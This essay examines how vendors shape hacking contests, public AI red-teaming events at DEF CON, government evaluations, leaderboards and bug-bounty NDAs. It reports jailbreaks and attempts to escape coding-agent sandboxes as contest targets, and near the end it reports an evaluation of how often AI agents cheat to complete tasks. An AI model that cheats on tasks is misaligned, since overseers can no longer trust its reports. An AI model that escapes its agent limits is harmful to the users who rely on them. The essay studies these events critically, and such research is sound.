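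Google set up Pwnium, a rival to Pwn2Own, at the same conference. It paid for attacks on Google's browser, Chrome, and required entrants to hand over the complete exploit. Researchers broke Chrome at both contests. The winners at Pwn2Own were from VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to government customers, and they declined to tell Google how they had escaped the sandbox.

A government might pay far more for such an exploit than a contest could, so the organisers might have had fewer entrants and less to show if they had demanded all the details. Google was still right that the rule put users at risk. A demonstration proved that Chrome was vulnerable, but Google's engineers couldn't repair a flaw they had never seen, and VUPEN's customers could go on exploiting it.

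Felten had defended a different freedom. His team wanted to tell everyone what it had found, including the vendor, whereas VUPEN wanted to tell its paying clients. The public would have learned from VUPEN's victory only that Chrome could be broken. A rule against withholding flaws from the vendor doesn't restrict a researcher who wants to publish, unless it also lets the vendor control the publication date.

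Google solved its problem with Pwnium, a contest against its own product that it organised, judged and paid for. Google had good reason to pay generously for flaws in Chrome, but a contestant who disagreed with its ruling had nobody else to appeal to. Pwn2Own later adopted the rule Google most wanted, which requires contestants to hand over every flaw they use, and Google returned as a sponsor. Contestants now give the flaws to ZDI, which passes them to the vendor.

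### The WhatsApp attack nobody saw

Meta's $1 million prize in 2025 was for a zero-click attack on WhatsApp, one that takes over a phone without its owner touching anything. A researcher called Eugene, the only publicly named member of Team Z3, was due to demonstrate an attack on the last day of the contest. ZDI first announced a delay, blaming travel complications and late flights, and later said he had withdrawn.

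In a statement on the withdrawal, Childs said that Meta "remains interested in receiving this research" and could deal with any problems "should they prove valid". He added that the organisers were disappointed to lose the public demonstration. Eugene described the contest as an "amazing event" but would not discuss the findings, citing his NDA. WhatsApp denied that there had been a viable exploit and told SecurityWeek that neither of the two bugs it received could be used to run an attacker's code on a phone.

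These accounts are less contradictory than they look. ZDI never vouched for the exploit, and Childs (2026) wrote in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that the contest had come "close to seeing a functioning exploit", which implies that nobody had seen one. His wording is more generous than WhatsApp's version, but an organiser might also write this to attract entrants for the following year. A researcher with a working attack would have given up the chance of $1 million by not showing it, unless a private arrangement offered something comparable. SecurityWeek found no information on whether Meta had paid for the research.

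SecurityWeek also did not report who the other party to Eugene's NDA was, when he signed it or how long it lasts. Meta may have required it, but it could equally have come from ZDI or been part of an arrangement that Eugene wanted for his own protection. Many bounty hunters also sign NDAs, but people expect to see the result of a contest.

The rules had little effect once Team Z3 withdrew its entry. ZDI gains the right to an exploit, and the vendor the right to be told about it, only after a successful demonstration. The stated penalty for withdrawing was a loss of ranking points. Trend Micro said in its press release that the team had shared the research privately so that any potential vulnerabilities could be patched. That may have been the best outcome for WhatsApp's users, but a public attempt would have tested both sides' claims in front of witnesses. Without one, only the researcher,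 the company whose product was the target, and an organiser in partnership with that company could describe the findings. A contest could partly address this by publishing a short technical assessment of every withdrawn entry after the usual 90 days, whether or not the flaws proved important.

### What changed in 2026

The next Pwn2Own in Ireland, in October 2026, offered $300,000 for a zero-click attack on WhatsApp, the same as in 2024, before Meta became a partner. The prize for an attack that needed one action by the victim fell from $500,000 to $200,000. Zero Day Initiative's rules barred only Trend Micro's staff and associates from competing, whereas a year earlier they had also barred employees of Meta, Synology and QNAP, so there was probably no vendor co-sponsor this time. The contest also dropped the storage and wearables categories, in which every target had come from one of those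 three companies. Childs said the organisers had removed most consumer devices, which may be the only reason those categories disappeared. Still, the change in prizes suggests that a co-sponsor's money draws researchers towards the co-sponsor's products, and that their attention fades when the money is withdrawn.

The contest in Berlin that May showed the same effect. Amazon Web Services (AWS) co-sponsored it, which allowed the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) to raise the reward for flaws in Firecracker, AWS's software for keeping customers' programs apart on shared machines. Under ZDI's rules, a successful attack on Firecracker was worth $100,000, against $60,000 for either of the two rival products in its category. AWS was paying people to attack its own software, so it would be odd to call this censorship. But a researcher with a few months to spare has to choose a target, so a company that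 sponsors nothing may get less scrutiny.

A company that declines to sponsor a contest can still have its products attacked there. In October, researchers earned $560,000 for attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). That was more than two-fifths of the $1,262,000 awarded for 98 new flaws (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). It is less clear whether contestants found flaws in WhatsApp. Gibson lists messaging among the categories where they found flaws, but Kovacs's summary of the successful targets mentions phones, printers, smart-home devices and AI tools, and no messaging app.

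The most consequential change in 2026 was to who could take part. The Berlin contest reached its capacity for the first time, and ZDI closed submissions early. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reported that dozens of rejected researchers were releasing their findings without a prize, which people called "revenge disclosure". One group, xchglabs, had 86 flaws ready. The contest had given such researchers a reason to accept its delay on publication, but once it rejected them, they could publish whenever they chose.

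ZDI responded by limiting entry to the October contest. Entrants had to have earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, either at earlier contests or by selling it flaws through its regular bounty programme, though the organisers could admit up to ten newcomers at their discretion. Registration would close at 80 entries. Childs presented this as a way to be fair after the overcrowding in Berlin, and nothing suggests that ZDI wanted to exclude critics. But the rule favours people who have already accepted ZDI's terms many times. A researcher who has never sold ZDI anything because they prefer to publish freely can now enter only if the organisers choose to admit them.

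AI products made up a growing part of the contest. The October targets included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that write and run software on a user's computer, with $40,000 on offer for each. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists an attempt on Codex for the first evening. To win, an attack had to run the contestant's code outside the limits the agent was supposed to respect. The rules excluded jailbreaks, in which someone persuades a model to ignore its restrictions, unless they led to code running outside those limits. By October the rules also excluded prompts that coerced a model into malicious actions.

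The rules listed neither Anthropic nor OpenAI as a co-sponsor, so the organisers probably drew this line themselves. It suits a contest with ten-minute attempts, because a judge can see whether code has run, while people may argue for hours about whether a model's answer was harmful. But it excludes many of the flaws researchers look for when they red-team a model, so an AI company's products could withstand every attempt at Pwn2Own even if its model readily gives dangerous advice.

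### Two ways to test a voting machine

Pwn2Own's organizers can buy a phone or a printer in a shop. Voting machines are harder to get because their makers sell them mainly to election authorities. Two events in the United States have dealt with this in opposite ways.

The Voting Village, which opened at DEF CON in 2017, operated without the voting-machine makers' consent. Its organisers bought used machines, many through online auctions, and let anyone at the conference take them apart. The DMCA, the law used to threaten Felten, might once have been an obstacle, but by then US copyright officials had temporarily exempted good-faith security research, including research on voting machines.

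Participants found ways into every machine at the first Village, and the organisers described the weaknesses in a public report that named the models. Virginia's election officials soon withdrew the state's remaining paperless touchscreen machines, partly because of the findings from DEF CON. Makers and some state officials objected that the conditions were unrealistic. Attackers had unlimited time with the hardware and no poll workers watching them, and some of the machines were obsolete. ES&S, the largest American maker, also warned that an event open to anonymous hackers might help foreign intelligence services.

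The complaint about old machines was fair, but the makers were partly to blame because they controlled the supply of new ones. In 2023 several makers offered an alternative, the Election Security Research Forum, and brought current equipment to it. They organised it through IT-ISAC, a group through which technology companies share information about threats. The researchers went through a selection process and agreed to coordinated disclosure.

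The forum gave researchers access to newer machines that the Village would have struggled to buy, and engineers from the companies were there to answer questions. A flaw found there was more likely to matter in the next election. In return, researchers accepted limits on who could attend and what they could publish straight away. The public knows much less about what they found than about the Village's results. That could mean the newer machines were better or that the makers fixed the problems quietly, and voters have no easy way to find out which.

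A maker can cooperate with a hacking event without closing it to the public. Makers of medical devices have brought their own equipment to a lab at DEF CON, where conference visitors could test it. For voting machines, the Village gives the forum's participants a fallback they would otherwise lack. If the makers stopped inviting critical researchers or held back their reports, those researchers could still buy an old machine and publish what they found, though they might wait years for current models to reach the second-hand market.

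## What did the AI companies control at the DEF CON red-teaming events?

The Voting Village did not need the manufacturers because anyone can buy a used voting machine. Most commercial AI models run only on their developers' servers, so an event where thousands of people attack them needs the companies' cooperation. That put the companies in a strong position when AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to machine learning, began planning a public attack on AI models in 2022. The village has held three of these events, called Generative Red Teams, and the companies had a different role in each.

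### How the 2023 event almost didn't happen

In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, founder Sven Cattell describes setting up image generators at a demonstration table at DEF CON in August 2022, where visitors enjoyed breaking them. Two people who had worked on red teaming at OpenAI and for Stability AI agreed that a crowd of hackers would assess such models more broadly. Cattell needed permission from DEF CON's organizers, because deliberately getting a model to produce hate speech on site breaks the conference's code of conduct. The organizers told him to get some vendors on board before coming back. The companies therefore had something close to a veto before negotiations started.

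OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users posted thousands of its worst answers online without warning the company first. A few vendors had shown interest in Cattell's event before the release, but none did afterwards. His team opened conversations by offering to coordinate disclosure. Friends inside the companies understood, but the lawyers and communications staff saw the team as more of the same people who were already making their lives difficult. By the end of January 2023, the team had decided to cancel the event.

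Austin Carson, the founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan. He arranged a trial run at the SXSW festival in March with community college students and an open-source model. A member of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended, and the office liked the idea because it fitted the AI principles it had already published. The vendors became interested again. When the organisers announced the event on 4 May, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to provide models, and Cohere and Meta joined later.

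Cattell credits both the successful trial and the White House with persuading the companies to take part, but refusing an event with White House backing would probably have looked worse for them than a few bad answers from a chatbot. The backing also meant that each company's most senior people had to agree, because the White House was going to announce the event. By the end of the negotiations, the organisers had accepted two more conditions, which were to keep the models anonymous and to disclose the findings six months after the conference. Both conditions protected the companies, though Cattell doesn't say who proposed them.

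### Who supplied the equipment

Companies with an interest in the results supplied most of what participants used. Scale AI, which helps AI developers train their models, built the testing platform and managed the access keys that let it send messages to each company's model. Ordinary keys would not have lasted long, since repeatedly asking for forbidden material can get an account banned. Most of the vendors were already Scale's customers and trusted it with similar keys. Google and NVIDIA both had models under attack. Google lent and configured the laptops, and NVIDIA gave the three winners graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

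Even before any vendor signed, the organisers wanted secured laptops so that participants would be less tempted to skip the agreed disclosure process. The laptops were a weak restraint, because a participant could still remember a bad answer and post it that evening. The event also relied on Scale's platform, and on the first morning people had trouble logging in. Scale's fix put their email addresses and passwords into web addresses, which security logs then recorded. Cattell's team deleted the passwords from its own logs but had only Scale's assurance about the company's logs.

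But participants could attack eight models without breaking anyone's terms of service or risking their own accounts, which they could not easily do elsewhere.

### A list of 21 challenges

Nothing in the organisers' accounts suggests that the companies chose who took part. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, counts 2,244 participants over two and a half days. (Its text gives 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the headline.) About 2,500 people queued on the opening day. SeedAI and its partners also brought community college students and residents of Greenwood, a historic Black neighbourhood in Tulsa.

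The companies had more say over what counted as a failure, because they helped choose the challenges. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make an arithmetical mistake, describe a place that doesn't exist or claim that one group of people is worth less than another. Independent judges awarded the points. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges, described the work as an "equal partnership with the LLM companies, White House, and civil society organizations". (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

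A participant who found a worse problem that wasn't on the list had no obvious way to score points for it. *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of the 2025 event, acknowledges that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". It would be unfair to blame only the companies, because the organisers chose the format themselves to suit what DEF CON attendees were used to, and any contest that works from a list will mostly find what is on it.

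### Results without names

The organisers promised a transparency report for February 2024 and a full public dataset for August. The report was at most about two months late, since *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) quoted it on 3 April. The data came early, as *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) cites a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub dated 7 June. This was a good record compared with the corporate events described so far, and a dataset of more than 17,000 conversations is far more than a bug bounty normally releases.

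The conversations carried no vendor labels, according to the report's summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Readers could not learn which company's model failed most often, or at what, so the conversations did not help anyone choose a chatbot for a school or a clinic. Nobody could check a year later whether a particular company had improved, and researchers could not tell whether an attack that worked on one company's model also worked on another's.

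The report had a reasonable case against ranking the vendors. Some had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided complete systems with extra layers of protection. A ranking would have made a company that brought a bare research model look careless beside one that brought a finished product. However, the vendors chose what to bring, so they partly created this problem. The mix of systems also makes the combined results hard to interpret, because a failure rate across all eight models covers both finished and unfinished products. The organisers could have labelled each conversation by type of system without naming any company.

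Anonymity also removed most of the pressure that coordinated disclosure normally puts on a vendor. The companies waited six months for a report that would show only that chatbots in general make mistakes.

Withholding the companies' names did little harm to findings about chatbots in general. The report found that the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, and that people could mislead a model by accident, by telling it what they already believed. In one example, a model wrote about Qatar's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

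The five authors included people from Google and Cohere, which had both provided models. They said they did the analysis independently, and that they sent the report to all their partners, including the companies, for review before publication. The companies may have corrected only factual errors, and they had little left to object to because their names had already been removed.

### One open model, 2024

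For the second event, in August 2024, AI Village chose a vendor that kept much less secret, the Allen Institute for AI, which had developed OLMo, one of the most open language models available. The organisers also dropped the list of challenges. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* defined a flaw as any way in which OLMo fell short of its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Participants had to show a pattern of bad answers rather than a single one, because a model whose output is partly random will always produce some.

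The vendor would accept or reject each report, and independent experts would settle disputes. Afterwards the organisers would publish everything, including "every report, every appeal", and all the model's inputs and outputs. The vendor conceded a lot compared with the 2023 terms, giving up anonymity and the six-month delay but keeping the right to make the first ruling.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the payments at $7,850, shared among 48 people, and neither publication explains the difference.

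The judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation that worked with the Allen Institute on OLMo, so the people ruling on OLMo's flaws were those responsible for its safety. Volunteer ombudspeople took the participants' side in discussions and helped them turn weak reports into acceptable ones. Their role was closer to that of an advocate than an appeal court, and McGregor and colleagues do not describe them as having any power to overrule the judges.

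The complete logs were a stronger safeguard. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the panel only the model's failures and omit its many acceptable answers. The logs also make it harder for the vendor to dismiss valid findings, because anyone who has them can repeat the analysis and object if a panel rejects a well-supported report.

### Changing the rules halfway through

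The panel changed its rules during the contest. Many participants expected to win by getting the model to say one forbidden thing, and grew frustrated when the judges sent their reports back. So on the first day the panel created a $50 bounty for interesting single examples and reserved $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so at the end of the day the panel ruled that jailbreaks no longer qualified for the $50 bounty.

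The second day's rules also required submissions in English because the judges had trouble assessing Japanese and Korean, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who won the prize for the best single submission. A language restriction makes a safety test less thorough, since a model may be easier to mislead in languages that its developers tested less.

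All of these changes had sensible reasons, and the contest had been planned and run within three months. One security engineer who disliked the new rule on jailbreaks kept going, produced better evidence and left with $2,350. But the organization whose product was under attack was also ruling on the claims, and it raised the standard of proof after seeing what people were finding. A company could do the same for a worse reason, such as protecting its share price. Participants at a commercial event would want the rules fixed in advance, or at least an outside judge who had to approve any change.

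The vendor also controlled the model card, the standard for deciding what counted as a flaw. The organisers deliberately made OLMo's card boastful so that there would be plenty to attack, but a commercial vendor has every reason to write a modest one. In the winning entry, a CSET researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The panel responded by adding a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues argue that this will protect responsible users, and it may. But the model could go on giving the advice, which would no longer count as a flaw. A vendor that can revise its model card whenever someone finds a violation can keep its number of recognised flaws low.

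Participants also lacked some of the information that the vendor had. Nobody showed them another document that already ruled out legal advice. While processing reports, the panel discovered that OLMo's safety filter was on a more permissive setting than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Neither problem looks deliberate, and the event's organizers wanted openness. A secretive company could presumably hide much more.

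The main public account, *To Err is AI*, comes from the vendor's side. Seven of its 13 authors worked at the Allen Institute and two more at UL, and the paper presents its lessons as six challenges for vendors. It is still candid about the wrong setting, the mid-contest changes and the frustrated engineer, none of which flatters its authors, and the prizewinner's account agrees with it on the main points. But a prizewinner has less reason to question the judging than someone whose report the panel rejected, who might have described the contest differently.

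### Attacking the tests in 2025

By 2025 the organisers had become suspicious of model cards as well as models. The card for OLMo relied on evaluations, which are sets of test questions with a program that checks the answers. AI Village said it became clear during the 2024 event that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. For example, a test result showing that a model refuses 95 per cent of toxic questions is unreliable if the questions are poor.

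For the third event, in August 2025, AI Village invited people to look for flaws in evaluations of AI models. It planned to offer several models, each built for a different task, with model cards based on open-source evaluations. It would pay bounties for proof that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong. It also planned to hold an online round with partners afterward.

Looking for flaws in the evaluations themselves is a promising way to reduce vendors' control. Companies publish evaluation scores whenever they release a model, and regulators and customers have little else to go on. A researcher who shows that a popular test misses much of the problem embarrasses every company that cites it, and researchers can examine an open-source test without a company's permission. But companies also use private tests, which outsiders can't inspect.

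The organisers also said they made the change because the findings of the first two events had come in formats that vendors found difficult to use at scale. Wanting findings that lead to repairs is reasonable, but an event that measures its success by how easily vendors can use the results is partly working for the vendors, which is roughly what its critics had complained about.

### Whom do public events serve?

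Singh and colleagues interviewed practitioners and participants and observed three public red-teaming events. Their main objection is that the public can test a system only after a company has built it, and has no say in whether or how to build it. Some practitioners also worried that red teaming was becoming "security theater", a performance of safety with little effect. One experienced red-teamer told them that developers often had no process for acting on the findings. Another practitioner pointed out that companies decide what to report about their internal red teaming.

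A community college student who took part at DEF CON in 2023 saw some good in opening up evaluation, but thought that the event made the companies look "really cool" from the outside while "on the inside, they're just harvesting data". She had a point about the data, since the transparency report itself suggested that vendors could use the conversations to measure how often their models refused requests or produced toxic text. Thousands of people had supplied these conversations in return for only the chance of a graphics card. Still, the organisers gave the same data to everyone, which a company running a private exercise would be unlikely to do.

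The event was also good publicity for the companies. A White House announcement presented them as willing to face hackers, and the terms of the event made it impossible to tell whose model had done badly. This doesn't mean they took part for the publicity, since a few months earlier their communications staff had been among those who wanted to stay out of it.

Some of the criticism came from people close to the project. One of the two groups behind the Singh report is linked to the AI Vulnerability Database, whose members wrote most of the first challenges for the SXSW trial. AI Village opened its 2025 announcement with the sentence "AI red teaming is broken." In an essay that DEF CON Franklin published under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", Cattell argued that nobody can properly red-team a model in public while the documentation of what the model should do is fragmented and the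 evaluations are inadequate. He wanted AI companies to run permanent disclosure programmes, like those for ordinary software, in which outsiders could also report faults in the evaluations.

The student thought the companies were getting too much out of the event, whereas Cattell thought public red teaming could not work without better documentation and evaluations. Both could be right, because a company might gain good publicity and some training data from an event that leaves its model about as safe as before.

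Cybersecurity professionals usually understand red teaming as breaking into an organisation's networks. But in most conversations about AI red teaming at DEF CON, people assumed it meant typing prompts into a model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. Attacks on the software around the model fell into a separate category. This scope suits vendors, because a rude answer from an anonymous chatbot does them much less damage than a stolen customer database.

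The organisers' reply is mostly about education. Carson argued that a small group without the public's life experience can't make AI safe for everyone. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that these events give people first-hand proof that they can make a model say anything, and so a reason to trust it less. Another student from the 2023 event wanted more people from her community to have the chance. Humane Intelligence's researchers also never presented public red teaming as a substitute for other safeguards. This is a convincing defence of the events as public education, and 2,244 people did learn something about chatbots. It is a much weaker defence of them as a check on the companies, because people can learn at an event that AI models fail without finding out anything that a particular company would rather hide.

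### A government exercise that stayed unpublished

If vendors' involvement is the problem, a government could run the event instead. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 attempt, which Humane Intelligence organised with involvement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifying round, and 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three models in fairly gentle scenarios, such as trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice or a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference that October.

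For the second exercise, four companies or other owners had applied to have their models or applications tested. The two teams of attackers also had to judge whether NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this kind of work. The teams, about 40 researchers in all, found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

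The report was never published. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on a Williams College website, and hinted at the reason by observing that it was January 2025, when the US presidency changed hands. The Decoder also says that political pressure was reportedly the reason, but neither source provides a document to prove it. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues still called the sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thanked their colleagues at NIST in the acknowledgements.

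There is no sign that the companies asked anyone to suppress the report. They had volunteered for the test and may have wanted the results. The government had kept control of publication, and it had its own reasons not to publish, or at least no sufficient reason to do so. The outcome was worse for the public than at the 2023 event, where the companies were involved in nearly everything but the organisers announced publication dates in advance and more or less kept to them.

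NIST did publish a report on the wider pilot programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes tests of seven applications from five organisations, using the meal-planner and spoiler scenarios. The public can therefore read about these milder tests, but has had to rely on participants and the press for information about the more serious ones.

### Gray Swan names the vendors

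Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, has shown that a public contest can name the vendors afterwards. Entrants in its red-teaming contests don't know which company's model they are attacking. By December 2026 it had run 19 of these contests and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One contest in spring 2025, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models and paid out $171,800 (Gray Swan, 2025).

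Unlike the DEF CON organisers, Gray Swan published a break rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, for each model by name after a contest that ended on 27 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3 per cent, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4 per cent. Hiding the names stops entrants from favouring or avoiding a famous company, but the names only need to be hidden during play. The DEF CON organisers could have published results by name after the 2023 event if the vendors had agreed.

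Knowing which model produced which answer also helps researchers. NIST, which collaborated with Gray Swan on research into one competition, found that attacks that worked against more robust models often worked against weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Researchers could not have found this pattern in the 2023 conversations, because those were not labelled by model.

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the tracker, which combines results from the contests and its own tests in 78 reports on named models. In a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's two best performers in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.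 Google would probably not have allowed its figure to be published if it had controlled publication.

Gray Swan calls its evaluations independent and has an independence policy, but the tracker's front page does not name the company's investors or customers, or the source of the prize money. The page's changelog entry for 2 December credits Meta, itself an AI developer, on the cheating test. The same entry adds results for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is Gray Swan's own line of protected models. The company therefore seems to be ranking AI developers while working with at least one of them and offering a product of its own.

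None of this shows that the rankings are wrong. Bond-rating agencies and car magazines have similar conflicts, and some of them do honest work. But a sponsor that can't remove its name from a table may influence which hazards the table covers, and that would be much harder to notice than a missing row. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, for the good reason that developers could otherwise train their models on them. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company whose income isn't shown on the page to make the questions fair.

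## What do non-disclosure agreements stop researchers from saying?

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event published the conversations with the companies' names removed. Most bug bounties release far less. Researchers who report a flaw through a bounty have often accepted a non-disclosure agreement, which may forbid them to describe the flaw, say whether the vendor fixed it, or even mention that the programme exists.

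### How a bounty NDA works

Most bounty hunters accept confidentiality as one clause among many when they open an account or submit a report, and few sign a document titled "non-disclosure agreement". Anyone who registers a username with Bugcrowd accepts its *Standard Disclosure Terms*. Under terms that HackerOne (2026) brought into force in May, a researcher who submits a report to a vendor also accepts that vendor's programme policy. The policy overrides HackerOne's disclosure guidelines wherever the two conflict, so a researcher who has read only the guidelines may not know what they have agreed to.

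Some vendors use a separate contract. OpenAI requires a signature before testing starts in its biology bounties, whereas the drone maker DJI sent a researcher its contract after telling him he had won. Researchers who dislike the terms can test something else if they see them at the start, but if they first see them after weeks of unpaid work, they have to sign or lose the money.

Researchers have to keep quiet about more than the flaw itself. Bugcrowd treats information about the systems under test, the sums paid to researchers and the existence of private programmes as confidential. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* also bars researchers from disclosing a private programme's name, its scope or any communication with its staff.

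The ban on discussing communications may do as much harm as the ban on discussing flaws. Palant, a researcher who took part in private programmes on both platforms, says vendors sometimes claim that they cannot reproduce a bug, or mark it as a duplicate of a barely related report. A researcher who feels cheated in a private programme can't warn others, as they could in a public one, so the next researcher doesn't know how the vendor treated the previous one.

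Confidentiality obligations often have no end date. In *The Disclosure Gap*, the pseudonymous researcher binreaper compared the terms of five bounty platforms in 2026 and found an expiry date at only one, the Dutch company Zerocopter, where confidentiality ends five years after the agreement does. binreaper uses all five platforms and dislikes their rules, but quotes the terms at length. YesWeHack, a French platform, requires researchers to delete their own reports when a programme closes. By comparison, *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, a guide from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, gives 45 to 90 days as the normal wait before public disclosure.

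Researchers who break the disclosure rules mostly risk having their accounts suspended or banned. HackerOne gives a final warning for the first unauthorised disclosure and a permanent ban for the second, though it can be harsher or more lenient. Under Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards*, a researcher gets two penalty points for revealing a private programme and four for publishing a flaw. Four points lead to a temporary suspension, and five lead to a ban. A vendor could also sue for breach of contract and may withdraw any promise not to take legal action over the hacking itself.

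Bugcrowd and HackerOne also punish threats to publish, with good reason, since some people use flaws to extort money. HackerOne forbids threats to disclose in violation of a programme's policy. Bugcrowd's rule, which carries a three-point penalty, makes no exception for a researcher who wants no money and tells the vendor that the details will come out in 90 days. Coordinated disclosure depends on that kind of warning, as Schneier repeated in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*.

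Even researchers who get permission to publish have to be careful about their tone. HackerOne expects public disclosures to educate other people without damaging a programme's reputation, and says they should not "cause damage or shame". An accurate account of a vendor ignoring a serious flaw for a year would probably cause both.

### The defaults at HackerOne and Bugcrowd

The platforms' standard settings for public programmes are more open than this suggests. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, either the researcher or the vendor can ask to publish a report once the vendor has closed it. If the vendor has fixed the flaw and nobody objects, the report becomes public within 30 days. Vendors can choose a stricter setting that requires their approval, and private programmes can switch publication off altogether, according to HackerOne's help page *Disclosure*.

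Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programmes. It says researchers can then publish after the fix, once the vendor has agreed to the date and the amount of detail. Neither platform's default gives the researcher the final decision.

| Situation | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Public programme, flaw fixed | Public within 30 days of a request, unless someone objects | Researcher may publish what the vendor approves |
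| Vendor rejects the report | Vendor must agree to publication | Vendor must agree to publication |
| Vendor ignores a request to publish | Researcher may publish after 180 days, unless the programme's policy forbids it | No deadline |
| Programme has no clear disclosure policy | Platform's guidelines apply | Non-disclosure |
| Private programme | Non-disclosure by default | Non-disclosure by default |

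HackerOne's 180-day exception is the most useful right that either platform gives researchers, but it is narrower than it used to be. An earlier version, which binreaper quotes, let a researcher publish if 180 days passed with the vendor "unable or unwilling" to provide a disclosure timeline. The version HackerOne adopted in July 2026 requires the researcher to make a formal request and follow up at least every 30 days. It applies only if the vendor has not responded, so a vendor can now keep a flaw secret by refusing the request.

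A vendor has even more control over publication if it answers the report but never fixes the flaw. Researchers can request publication only after the vendor closes the report. If the vendor accepts that the flaw is real but leaves the report open for years, the 180 days would apparently never begin. HackerOne also requires an unrepaired flaw to stay private when the repair is complicated, and sets no time limit.

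The vendor can also close the report as "informative" or "not applicable", meaning it sees nothing to fix. The researcher still can't publish without permission, and HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* makes clear that disagreeing with the vendor's rating doesn't change this. This restriction is hard to defend, because secrecy protects nobody if the vendor is right that the report describes nothing dangerous, and users need to know if the vendor is wrong. Some rejected reports contain customers' data or other confidential details, but a researcher could remove those before publishing.

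Bugcrowd applies the same rule to duplicates and to flaws outside a programme's scope. If researchers want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw, Bugcrowd advises them to report it directly to the vendor. In a guide for the public, Bugcrowd explains that when a company ignores a report, most researchers send a reminder, then set a deadline, then publish as a last resort. A researcher who followed these steps with a flaw submitted through Bugcrowd, and published it without the vendor's consent, could receive seven points and a ban.

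The defaults for public programmes also cover only a small part of the business, at least at Bugcrowd, which told the trade magazine CSO in 2020 that 90 per cent of its bounty programmes were private.

### DJI and Kevin Finisterre, 2017

The Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty programme in August 2017, soon after the US Army had stopped using its drones over security concerns. It offered $100 to $30,000 per report. Lillian (2017) reports in *DJI Data Security Debacle Ensues from Bug Bounty Program* that the announcement left the programme's limits vague. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre therefore asked whether DJI's servers were included, and DJI confirmed that they were. DJI's developers had left secret keys in code on the public site GitHub, and Finisterre was able to access customers' flight logs, passports and driving licences.

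On 28 September DJI told Finisterre that he had won the top prize, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). The contract arrived almost a month later. By signing it, he would have agreed not to discuss his work in public, or even to reveal that he had done security work for DJI, according to *Dji bug bounty program conflict researcher* (2017). The contract gave him no protection against legal action. While he and DJI argued over the wording, DJI's lawyers sent a letter that mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.

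Finisterre showed the contract to several lawyers, who all disliked it. Hiring one to negotiate something he could sign would have cost several thousand dollars. He gave up the $30,000 and published an 18-page account in November.

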